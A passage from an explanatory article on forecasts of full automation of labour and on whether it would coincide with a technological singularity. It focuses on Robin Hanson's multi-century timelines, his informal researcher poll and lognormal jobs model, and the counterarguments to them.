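# Will full automation of labour take centuries, and would it be the technological singularity?

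## What full automation and the singularity mean

Full automation of labour is the point at which, for every occupation, engineers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. "Technological singularity" is a looser term, which writers have used since the 1950s for several kinds of break in the pace of technical or economic change, most of them connected with machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Forecasts for full automation range from the next few years to several centuries from now, and forecasters also disagree about whether it would be the singularity.

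Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued at greater length than anyone else that full automation is probably more than a century away (the multi-century view) and that it would be the same event as the singularity (the coincidence claim). Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose machines take three hundred years to master the last occupation. World output might leap at that moment, or it might have leapt two centuries earlier, when machines took over research but people still cut hair and fitted pipes. It might also never leap, because the last occupations to be automated were by then a tiny share of the economy. The same possibilities are open if full automation arrives in 2040. And someone convinced that full automation would raise growth to unprecedented rates could still expect it soon or centuries from now. The two questions are connected in one respect,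 because machines that improve machines, if they came first, would presumably shorten the wait for everything else.

### What counts as full automation

A predicted date for full automation means little unless the forecaster specifies whether it refers to tasks or whole occupations, and whether the machines must be in use or only possible to build. The forecaster also needs to specify whether the machines must cost less than human workers, and how the forecast treats jobs that customers want a human to do.

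The most widely cited definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, which applies the same test to whole occupations and requires that, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any part of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

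HLMI and full automation are nearly the same milestone by definition. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. But full automation could come later than HLMI if tasks are defined narrowly. A surgeon, one of the occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about, reads scans, decides whether to operate, cuts, controls bleeding, stitches and explains the risks to a family. Even if a separate machine beat surgeons at each of these tasks, no hospital could hand over an operation, because part of a surgeon's skill is knowing when to drop one task for another as an artery gives way. If running the whole operation also counts as a task, then HLMI has not arrived either. An occupation could also become automatable before HLMI arrives. For example, a machine might treat the patient by a quite different procedure while no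 machine can stitch by hand as well as a surgeon does.

The respondents did not treat full automation and HLMI as equivalent. Their aggregate forecast put full automation about seventy years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through these cases may have made their forecasts later. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or allowed time for adoption despite being told not to. Two forecasters could therefore both cite this survey, one reporting that AI researchers expect machines to outdo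 people by mid-century and the other that they expect it in the next century.

Feasibility is a lower bar than adoption. For the narrower tasks in the same survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Law, habit, retraining and the cost of replacing equipment all slow the move from such a demonstration to a workplace without people. Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, identifies human inertia as the main obstacle in Forbes (2025). The difference affects the coincidence claim as well as the date, because a robot surgeon that no hospital uses adds nothing to world output. Any singularity that consists of faster economic growth requires adopted automation, but most forecasts of full automation concern feasibility, so deriving a growth date from them also requires an estimate of how long adoption will take.

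Requiring machines to do the work "more cheaply" can shift the date of full automation by a century, even if the machines never improve. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, describes a case in which robots able to do any job are possible but cost too much to build. Firms begin to build them once the stock of ordinary equipment per worker exceeds the price of a robot worker multiplied by α/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income before robots are introduced. If α is one third, the multiplier is one half, so a $10 million robot that replaces one worker becomes worth building once the average worker has more than $5 million of equipment. Economic growth raises equipment per worker, and wages with it, while the robot's price stays the same, so equipment per worker eventually crosses the threshold.

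How long "eventually" lasts depends on how far the economy starts from the threshold. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labour-augmenting technology (advances that make each worker count for more) in the developed world at about 2 per cent a year. If equipment per worker grows at that pace, an economy that starts with a tenth of the level that would justify the robot needs about 116 years to reach it. Two people could therefore date full automation a century apart in the same history, if one
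 dates it by the first machine that can do every job and the other by the first such machine that undercuts wages. The survey wordings and the definition at the head of this section use the later date.

People may want a person to do some jobs, and the survey's jury exclusion covers a good deal of paid work. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI itself. They add that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, although engines outperformed both long ago. Labour could therefore be fully automatable, in the survey's sense, while many people still earned wages. Chace's "economic singularity" is instead the moment when the vast majority of people no longer have jobs, which is close to adopted full automation but allows for some remaining jobs. *The economic singularity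 discussion paper and questions*, on his website, defines the same moment more strictly, in terms of every task that a human might perform.

### The senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered discussion of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-faster technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark survives largely because later writers quoted it. One was the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who treated it as an early statement of his own idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In Ulam's account, von Neumann did not specify a mechanism for the singularity or a way to measure it, and later writers proposed different ones.

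#### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and many later accounts start from this mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later described the process as cognitive reinvestment, in which gains in intelligence go back into producing more intelligence.

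An explosion of this kind does not need full automation. It can begin once machines can do the work of designing better machines, even if people still do other jobs, such as driving lorries. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. This would lead to an "explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. In his scenario, the explosion then leads to mass automation, because the main machines design low-grade robots that cause unemployment.

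Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either. It would let the loop start, because it includes automating the work of AI researchers. Whether the loop then speeds up depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. An editor's note printed with Good's 1962 essay warned that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. In the models Trammell and Korinek review, automating research while people still do the production can make growth accelerate without limit or leave it bounded, depending on how well research can be done in parallel and what else constrains it.

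#### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his view, people cannot see past it because minds greater than theirs will be making the decisions. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

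Vinge listed four possible routes to the singularity, and AI was only one of them. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become close enough to make the users superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He thought that amplifying human minds was very likely easier than building artificial ones. If the singularity came through enhanced people, it could arrive while humans still did a great many jobs. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, but he listed this as a symptom of the approaching singularity.

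It is harder to say whether full automation would count as the singularity for Vinge. Machines that outperform the best physicist, the best novelist and the best general look superhuman by any ordinary standard. But the definition of full automation allows a different machine for each occupation, and a world run by thousands of specialised machines under human direction might stay fairly predictable. Vinge would probably reply that such a world could not last, since he had little doubt that machines of greater than human intelligence would follow shortly after machines of human level. That is a forecast, and it could prove wrong even if full automation is achieved.

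#### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave "singularity" its best-known popular meaning in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined it as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected the curve of progress to look almost vertical to unenhanced humans before the middle of the century.

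If the singularity is a period, it has no sharp boundary, which makes this sense of the word hard to test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but also that it was one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Machines still couldn't do plenty of work at the time, so the singularity in this usage clearly doesn't require full automation. Kurzweil expected people and their technology to merge until nobody could tell them apart, and it would then be meaningless to ask whether a machine does a job more cheaply than a person. Full automation wouldn't be sufficient either, because if it happened over two centuries, one occupation at a time, it might pass without any generation noticing an abrupt change.

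#### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it goes to infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth never does this, however fast it is, because every doubling takes the same amount of time. But a quantity can reach infinity if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

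That arithmetic applies to any quantity, so it does not depend on full automation. Full automation does not produce infinite output in the standard models either. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can build machines, and the number that each can build in a year rises at a constant percentage rate, output grows faster than exponentially. It is still finite on every date. Kurzweil likewise called the growth rates on his own curve extreme but finite. Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a technological singularity, but state in *The Economics of p(doom)* that output cannot physically reach infinity. Hardly anyone therefore defends this sense of the singularity as a literal forecast. Economists use curves that reach infinity to signal that a model breaks down beyond some date and that something outside it must take over.

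#### The economists' jump in the growth rate

Hanson's sense of "singularity" matters most for the coincidence claim. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described an economy with a slow mode of growth, in which human impatience limits the return on investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits how much people can invest. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, drew on history instead. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson counts each switch from one mode to the next as a singularity, and another could lie ahead.

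By this standard, singularities have already happened without anything like full automation, so full automation is not a requirement. Hanson wrote that a speed-up like the last two, by a factor of 60 to 250, would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Either range implies much faster growth than what economists usually call explosive growth, in which world output grows by roughly 30 per cent a year, about ten times the pace of recent decades, and doubles in a little over two and a half years. A world with explosive growth could therefore count as a singularity for most economists and still fall far short of Hanson's next growth mode.

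Full automation, if adopted, comes closest to being sufficient here. Trammell and Korinek find that growth accelerates radically under almost any standard assumptions once machines can replace workers throughout production. The main exception is an irreplaceable resource in fixed supply, which would eventually hold back growth whatever the machines could do. But the result does not require every occupation to be automated. Hanson likewise wrote in IEEE Spectrum that machines able to do "most important mental tasks" as well as people seem enough, and he allowed that some work only humans can do might remain after the change. Read strictly, his account puts the jump in growth somewhat before full automation. The claim that the two coincide then means that they happen close together, and how close depends on how long the last few occupations take to automate.

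### Who holds which view

The economists Growiec and Prettner define the singularity as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input, and they call the arrival of AI that can do every economically valuable task its threshold. Full automation would then be the singularity almost by definition, whatever happened to growth. They separately predict that output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. They also argue that the outcome depends on adoption, because keeping slow human decision-makers in the loop would prevent a singularity. They cite estimates from 2027 to 2047 for the arrival of AI that can do every such task, and see a growing consensus that it is approaching fast.

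Chace also expects a short timescale, but he treats full automation and the technological singularity as separate events. In Forbes he calls 2040 a very reasonable possibility for the economic singularity, and he expects a gap of a few years between that and the technological singularity, by which he means superintelligence. His comment that there is more to life than jobs suggests that he expects the jobs to go first, though he does not commit to an order. Hanson treats the two as a single event and expects it to take much longer. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

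The remaining combination has no well-known advocate, but it is coherent. Someone might hold it if they expected machines to overtake scientists within a generation but nurses and electricians only after several centuries, or if they expected machines to spread slowly without ever changing the growth rate.

| When full automation comes | Relation to the singularity | Holder | What "singularity" means there |
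|---|---|---|---|
| A century or more | One event | Hanson | A jump to a faster growth mode |
| Decades | One event | Growiec and Prettner | An economy that needs no human input |
| Decades | Two events, a few years apart | Chace, in Forbes | The arrival of superintelligence |
| A century or more | Two events, or no singularity | No well-known holder | Open |

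## The case that full automation is centuries away

Since at least 2011, Hanson has publicly forecast when human-level AI will arrive, with estimates ranging from "within a century" to "a great many centuries". By human-level AI he usually means machines that could replace people in nearly all work at a competitive price, which is close to full automation of labour. He bases his forecasts on earlier waves of excitement about AI, the way innovation usually proceeds, an informal poll of researchers, and a simple model of how jobs differ in difficulty.

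### Hanson's dates, 2011 to 2026

Hanson's earliest forecast was his shortest. In October 2011, a comment signed with his name on the economics website Econlib (2011) said that "within a century we will see a speedup and a big sudden effect", but that the world was not yet close to that point. Ten months later, in *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) wrote that human-level AI was at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries", if research kept its current pace. In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), Chace summarised him as expecting machines to make most people unemployed, but not for "many decades, probably centuries". Hanson quoted that summary in his review of the book without objecting to it.

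He still estimated a century or more when AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, contrasted this with the fifty years that AI researchers tended to give, and thought the gap explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

Hanson gave his most precise date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview with the magazine Return. Asked for the year by which he gave even odds that a machine would match or exceed most people in every intellectual domain, he answered roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about that year but "pretty sure" that such a machine would not arrive within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it. The interview is undated but most likely took place in 2021 or 2022, because Hanson names GPT-3 and DALL-E, which OpenAI released in 2020 and 2021, as the demonstrations then making news and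 does not mention ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022. The thirty years would therefore end in the early 2050s.

Since then he has been less definite. The topics listed for an undated episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution include full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years" and an innovation pause of several centuries, Hanson's term for a long stop in innovation as population and the economy shrink. The list does not show how likely he thought either was. In *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), Hanson wrote that recent events had not taught people much more about AI's social impact. A later 2026 post, *This Time Is Always Different*, treats AI as one more in a long series of big changes. Neither post gives a date. When readers raised timescales in the comments, someone replied under both posts that the post had made no claim about them. That person was almost certainly Hanson,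 because he refers to the posts as his own.

These dates differ partly because Hanson thinks human-level AI could arrive by either of two routes. Programmers could keep improving ordinary software, or engineers could scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer, which he calls an emulation, or em. His estimate of "2 to 4 centuries", from a talk on *The Age of Em*, was for the software route. In Return he guessed that emulations were a bit more likely to get there first than systems built on language models. His median of 2150 is for whichever route succeeds first, which is compatible with software alone taking until 2300 or later. That median is about 125 years away, nearer to one century than to several, and the multi-century view requires both routes to be slow.

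### Seventy years of impressive demonstrations

Hanson distrusts early dates partly because of his own experience. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about striking new demonstrations of AI, concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people, left his course and moved to Silicon Valley. He spent nine years in AI research. He told Return that he had been quite wrong, because similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and each time many people have thought human-level AI was close. He told AI Impacts that there had been booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, as well as the one then under way. The main evidence in each was that machines could do something new.

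Hanson argued that demonstrations mislead because people do not notice most of what their own minds do, and so underestimate how much a machine would have to reproduce. In the 1960s, some researchers did not appreciate how varied problems are. They reasoned that anything able to play chess must be intelligent, and that a machine that mastered chess could master the rest. Hanson said that someone with decades in the field can look at a success such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and list the simplifications that made Go easier than ordinary work.

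The false alarms alone justify a late forecast, but they don't justify being "pretty sure" that thirty years is too soon. Suppose a forecaster knows only that seven decades of excitement, from the 1950s to the 2010s, ended without human-level AI. She treats each decade as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts with no view about that chance. By a standard rule of probability due to Laplace, the chance that the next *n* decades also fail is 8/(8 + *n*). The chance of success is then one in nine in the next decade, 27 per cent within thirty years, and 50 per cent within eighty years, which is not far from Hanson's date.

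The calculation also assumes that the current decade resembles the others, which critics dispute. Hanson accepted in 2019 that the comparison was one of degree. He thought AlphaGo was a larger jump than a perfectly smooth history would contain, but no larger than several others in seventy years of computing. By 2026, some former sceptics saw the jumps differently. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who describes his position as that of a conservative sceptic of 2006 updated for late 2026. Aaronson says that if recent AI news had been sent back to him twenty years ago, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, and he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove theorems.

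Recent forecasts have also mostly expected too little progress, whereas the false-alarm argument relies on a history of people expecting too much too soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI researchers had all expected too little. His own projections from March 2025 were also too slow. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

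Todd's comparison covers only eighteen months, and it concerns what AI systems can do, which Hanson says has misled people before. Hanson would rather track the share of the world's pay that goes to AI. Aaronson also remarks that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Full automation would include housework, and an AI's ability to prove theorems may be as poor a guide to its ability to do housework as skill at chess was to proving theorems. Still, anyone who counts the 2020s as an eighth false alarm now has to explain why the forecasts were too low.

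### Innovation in small steps

Hanson thinks a single discovery is rarely big enough to make the next prediction come true after earlier ones have failed. In the AI Impacts interview, he used "lumpiness" to mean how far progress depends on a few big advances. His favourite measure is citations. In any academic field, a few papers are cited very often but account for a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is much the same across fields, including mathematics. He also recalled a series of the best locomotives from about 1800 onwards, in which the largest jumps in speed or efficiency made up a small part of the overall gain. A big idea also usually needs many small ones before it is useful, which makes progress smoother still.

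Unlike the false alarms, this argument narrows the range of possible dates. Suppose human-level AI is two hundred years away on average. Hanson pointed out that if it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, there is a half per cent chance of it next year, and the chance over thirty years is about 14 per cent. If it depends instead on a hundred successive discoveries, each taking two years on average, the mean is still two hundred years, but the standard deviation falls from two hundred years to twenty, and success within thirty years becomes practically impossible.

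That example assumes the two hundred years. A hundred small steps of four months each would take only thirty-three years, and progress would be just as smooth. Small steps mean that full automation can't arrive without warning, but they don't determine how soon that warning comes. Several forecasts of early automation rest on smooth trends. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. The forecast doesn't require a sudden breakthrough, since it is based mainly on the exponential growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete.

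Hanson's view of intelligence is meant to fill part of this gap. He thinks that minds are clever because they contain many tools, most of them useful for only a few purposes, and that schools, firms and nations also get most of their abilities from many specific tools. On this view, there might be a hundred thousand pieces, and engineers would have to supply them all. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a quality that John von Neumann had more of than other people would instead expect to find about five deep principles.

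Language models give a reason to doubt the last step. Return's editors noted in their introduction to the interview that these systems write stories, make pictures from descriptions and solve problems that nobody trained them to handle. The timetable depends on how many things people have to invent, and that number falls if one training method produces thousands of small tools from data. Hanson could reply that a trained model is itself a heap of small tools, and he might be right that intelligence is that messy, but people would not have to invent each tool separately.

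Hanson's account of human origins raises a different difficulty. He thinks human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying, fine movement and control of the voice carried our ancestors over a threshold. They could then accumulate culture, which led to everything since. Hanson uses this account to argue that there is no grand secret of intelligence left to discover. A critic can accept the account and still conclude that small improvements sometimes have enormous effects once they cross a threshold, and that nobody knows where the threshold for machines lies. Hanson did say that his view would shift if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

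### The fraction of the distance covered

To estimate how far AI is from human ability, Hanson relies on a poll of his own. In August 2012, nearly two decades after leaving the field, he attended UAI, a conference on probability in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences true and 8 per cent relevant to the main event, which he considered a good result on a very hard problem. In *AI Progress Estimate* he guessed that in twenty years the parts of AI he knew best had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

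He kept asking people with long experience and added their answers to the post until 2017. The table gives most of the answers that included a number. The last column is twenty years divided by the share covered, minus the twenty years already spent.

| Researcher | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
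| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last five years | 180 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| Timothy Meese | Early vision | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last five years | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
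| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Two respondents, Boi Faltings and Kautz, said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had already reached human level twenty years before. Hanson asked everyone to judge a field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could use hindsight to pick the areas that had done well.

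If a field covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human level every twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, the range Hanson often quotes. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts used the answers he collected to estimate a median of 372 years from 2020, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the *median* field reaches human level. Full automation may take even longer, because it has to wait for the slowest field that any occupation depends on. If robotic grasping really had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance, automating the last manual jobs would take thousands of years at a constant rate of progress.

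The sample is an obvious weakness, because Hanson questioned only about fifteen people, whom he happened to meet at conferences and private events. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, rated the poll lower for that reason in a review of forecasts. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that AI researchers who gave dates said thirty or forty years, while Hanson's respondents reported progress that implied centuries. Grace suggested that he might have asked people who worked in slow fields or were hard to impress. *AGI Timelines* (2016) reports Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson chose an informal survey over ones with validated methods because he preferred its results.

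In a larger survey in 2016, machine learning researchers stated how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance it had covered in that time. Extrapolating their answers in the same way, AI Impacts got a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with twenty years' experience. The median for respondents with that much experience was 142 years, but there were only eight of them. It was 86 years for the 38 respondents with at least ten years in their area, and 24 years for the 69 with less.

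Veterans may give longer estimates because they have learned how hard the problems are. Another possible reason is that their averages include slow early decades that newcomers never saw. Respondents' reports of acceleration fit this second explanation. Two thirds of those in the 2016 survey thought progress in their area was speeding up, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on this he recorded.

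The estimate depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same pace, it needs another 380 years. If the total distance covered doubles every twenty years, it needs another 86 years, and if the total doubles every ten years, it needs 43.

There is good reason to expect something like doubling, because the inputs to research have grown exponentially. Over the two decades before Hanson's poll, the computing available to AI researchers rose by a factor of roughly a thousand. Extending the progress of those decades in a straight line assumes that computing keeps growing at the same rate. There are between eighteen and nineteen two-decade periods in 372 years, so the projection has human-level AI arriving after computing has grown by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. That is far more computing than evolution could have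 used to produce human brains. Critics take this as a reason to reject the straight line and to read the researchers' percentages as the early part of a curve that steepens. A defender can answer that computing was never the obstacle, and that people still would not know how to build a human-level machine if computing were free. In that case, the steady progress of those twenty years came from human ideas, and a forecast has to account for how the supply of ideas would change with the number of researchers and the help they get from machines.

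Hanson defends the poll on psychological grounds. He told AI Impacts that people asked about AI in general think abstractly and neglect obstacles, whereas a researcher asked about her own specialty remembers the problems she has been unable to solve for twenty years. He also pointed out that survey respondents give much later dates when the question mentions jobs. Inconsistent answers are a reason to doubt the fifty-year forecasts. They also cast doubt on the percentages, since no one has defined a unit for measuring whether a field is 5 per cent of the way to human ability.

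Some of the answers are now old enough to check. If progress were linear, Kautz's 2016 estimate would put machines about 15 per cent of the way to human ability in language by 2026, and Cardie's 2013 estimate would put them about a third of the way. Even people who regard language models as shallow would struggle to defend the 15 per cent figure. The answers about robotic hands have held up better, and full automation depends on hands as well as language.

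### Exponential computing, steady automation

Hanson's blog post *Lognormal Jobs* gives a simple model of how computing power could grow exponentially without automation doing the same, or arriving in a flood once it becomes noticeable. Each job requires a certain amount of computing power before a computer can take it over. The amounts differ so widely that it makes sense to measure them on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the power by ten. Hanson assumes that on this scale the jobs form a bell curve, with many in the middle and few at either end. Computing power that grows exponentially moves along this scale at constant speed. It therefore crosses the bell curve steadily from left to right, and machines can do every job to the left of the point it has reached.

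The automated share of jobs after *t* years is Φ(*z* + *vt*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a bell curve to the left of a given point), *z* is the line's starting position in standard deviations from the mean, and *v* is its speed in standard deviations a year. The speed equals the yearly growth of computing on the logarithmic scale divided by the spread of the jobs.

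The table starts with an economy that has automated 16 per cent of jobs, which puts the line one standard deviation below the mean. It shows how long further automation would take at three speeds. The last row gives the total growth in computing by the end if computing power per dollar rises tenfold every eight years, which is close to its long-run pace.

| Share of jobs automated | 0.01 a year | 0.017 a year | 0.1 a year |
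|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 years | 60 years | 10 years |
| 84% | 200 years | 120 years | 20 years |
| 97.7% | 300 years | 180 years | 30 years |
| 99.9% | 400 years | 240 years | 40 years |
| Growth in computing by then | 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10⁵ |

The same model, with the same exponential growth in computers, can thus give nearly full automation in four centuries or in forty years, depending on the speed, which the bell curve does not determine. At every speed, half of the waiting time goes on the last 16 per cent of jobs. The curve also never reaches 100 per cent. In an economy with a thousand occupations, 99.9 per cent automation leaves one, and a date for full automation in the strict sense requires a separate guess about that occupation.

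Hanson infers a slow speed of automation from history. In a review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* for the magazine Reason, he considered Ford's warning that many jobs might need about the same computing power, in which case machines would take them all at nearly the same time. He answered that computer prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines displaced workers at a fairly steady rate, so jobs must differ greatly in the power they require. This is a strong reply within the model. At 0.1 standard deviations a year, an economy that is 16 per cent automated now would have been about 0.1 per cent automated twenty years ago and practically zero before that. Automation would have been negligible for most of the computer age and then risen suddenly, rather than at the fairly steady rate Hanson describes.

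Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, describes a statistical study of American jobs that gives a figure for the speed. Over twenty years, the average job changed in ways that made it more suitable for automation, by about a third of a standard deviation. That is 0.017 a year, the middle column of the table. The unit does not quite fit the model, because the study measured how automated jobs are, while the model concerns the computing they require. Hanson thought that much of the change had little to do with better computers. When a firm automates one task, the tasks next to it become more regular and better documented, and so easier to automate, much as settlers find it worthwhile to clear land near existing farms. This process can continue slowly for a long time with existing technology. It can also speed up, and according to a reply to a comment on the post, it would be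 lumpier on uneven ground, for instance after settlers cross a mountain into a good valley.

Econlib raised an objection in 2011 that applies to the steady record: a long S-curve looks like a straight line near the bottom. How much this matters depends on how far along the curve the economy is. If 16 per cent of jobs have already been displaced, the bell curve allows the yearly rate of displacement to rise by only about two thirds before it peaks, but if only 0.1 per cent have, the rate could rise ninetyfold. To predict a steady future, Hanson therefore has to assume that a good part of the curve is already behind us. This is hard to check, because no one has a list of all the jobs that computers might one day do and the computing power each would require.

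The more serious objection is that the computing requirements of jobs may not form a single bell curve. Human brains are all about the same size, and seeing, moving and handling objects take up a sizeable part of them. If most of the remaining jobs use at least a twentieth of a brain, their requirements cluster within a factor of twenty of each other, and computing that grows tenfold every eight years would cross that range in about a decade. The steady displacement of the past seventy years would then have come from easier jobs with scattered requirements, such as adding up columns and routing telephone calls, and would not show how quickly jobs will be automated once machines reach the cluster. In a reply beneath *Lognormal Jobs*, a commenter, apparently Hanson, disputes that the cluster exists, arguing that evolution gave people brains for the hardest things they had to do and that most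 paid work demands far less.

The last row of the table supports the cluster, or at least something narrower than Hanson's spread. At 0.01 standard deviations a year, the jobs at the top of the curve need about 10⁵⁰ times as much computing as those that machines are taking over now. No human job can need that much, because a human brain does it, and physical limits would stop computing from growing by that factor. So if automation takes four centuries, the reason must be something other than computing power: software that nobody knows how to write, robots that stay expensive, or the slow rearrangement of workplaces that Hanson describes in his colonisation post. Any of these could last for centuries. But the model predicts a constant speed because computing grows steadily, and that reason no longer holds if something else limits automation.

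### Other forecasts of slow change

Few other prominent sceptics today expect full automation to take as long as Hanson does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of slow change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes this passage and remarks that slow timelines are no longer as slow as they once were. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He limited his framework to the period before any discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI, and did not put full automation centuries away.

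On the other side, *My AI Opinions* gives a 75 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2045, and attributes the remaining probability largely to the possibility that its author is fundamentally wrong. That milestone excludes manual work and the hardest tenth of knowledge work, so full automation could still be far off even if AI reaches it by 2045. If 90 per cent of all jobs were automated by 2045 and the rest followed Hanson's bell curve, reaching 99.9 per cent would take about another 17 years at the fastest speed in the table and about 170 at the slowest.

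## The argument that falling population will delay automation

Anyone who projects past progress in AI centuries ahead assumes that innovation will continue that long. Hanson writes in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that his default picture of the future now includes a falling population and, starting in about forty years, several centuries of economic decline and paused innovation. If engineers cannot automate all work before then, full automation has to wait until population and the economy have recovered.

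### Why innovation would stop

Apart from a few jumps between growth modes, the world economy has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time. Hanson's post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* attributes this to two effects that offset each other. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find, but a richer world with better tools can search harder. In a shrinking economy, new ideas get no easier to find and fewer resources go into finding them. An economy that had shrunk to 40 per cent of its peak size would therefore innovate at 40 per cent of its peak rate or less.

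A reader objected that this describes a slowdown, not a halt. Hanson explains that total innovation to date is proportional to total economic activity to date. In a growing economy, the latest decade makes up a large part of that total, so it adds noticeably to what people already know. In a shrinking economy, each decade adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling. If an economy halves every sixty years, all its future output will equal only 87 years of output at its peak size.

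Hanson also expects firms to lose economies of scale. A chip factory that pays for itself when it supplies eight billion people may not when it supplies two billion. Innovation would not restart as soon as population began to rise, because the economy would first have to regain its old size.

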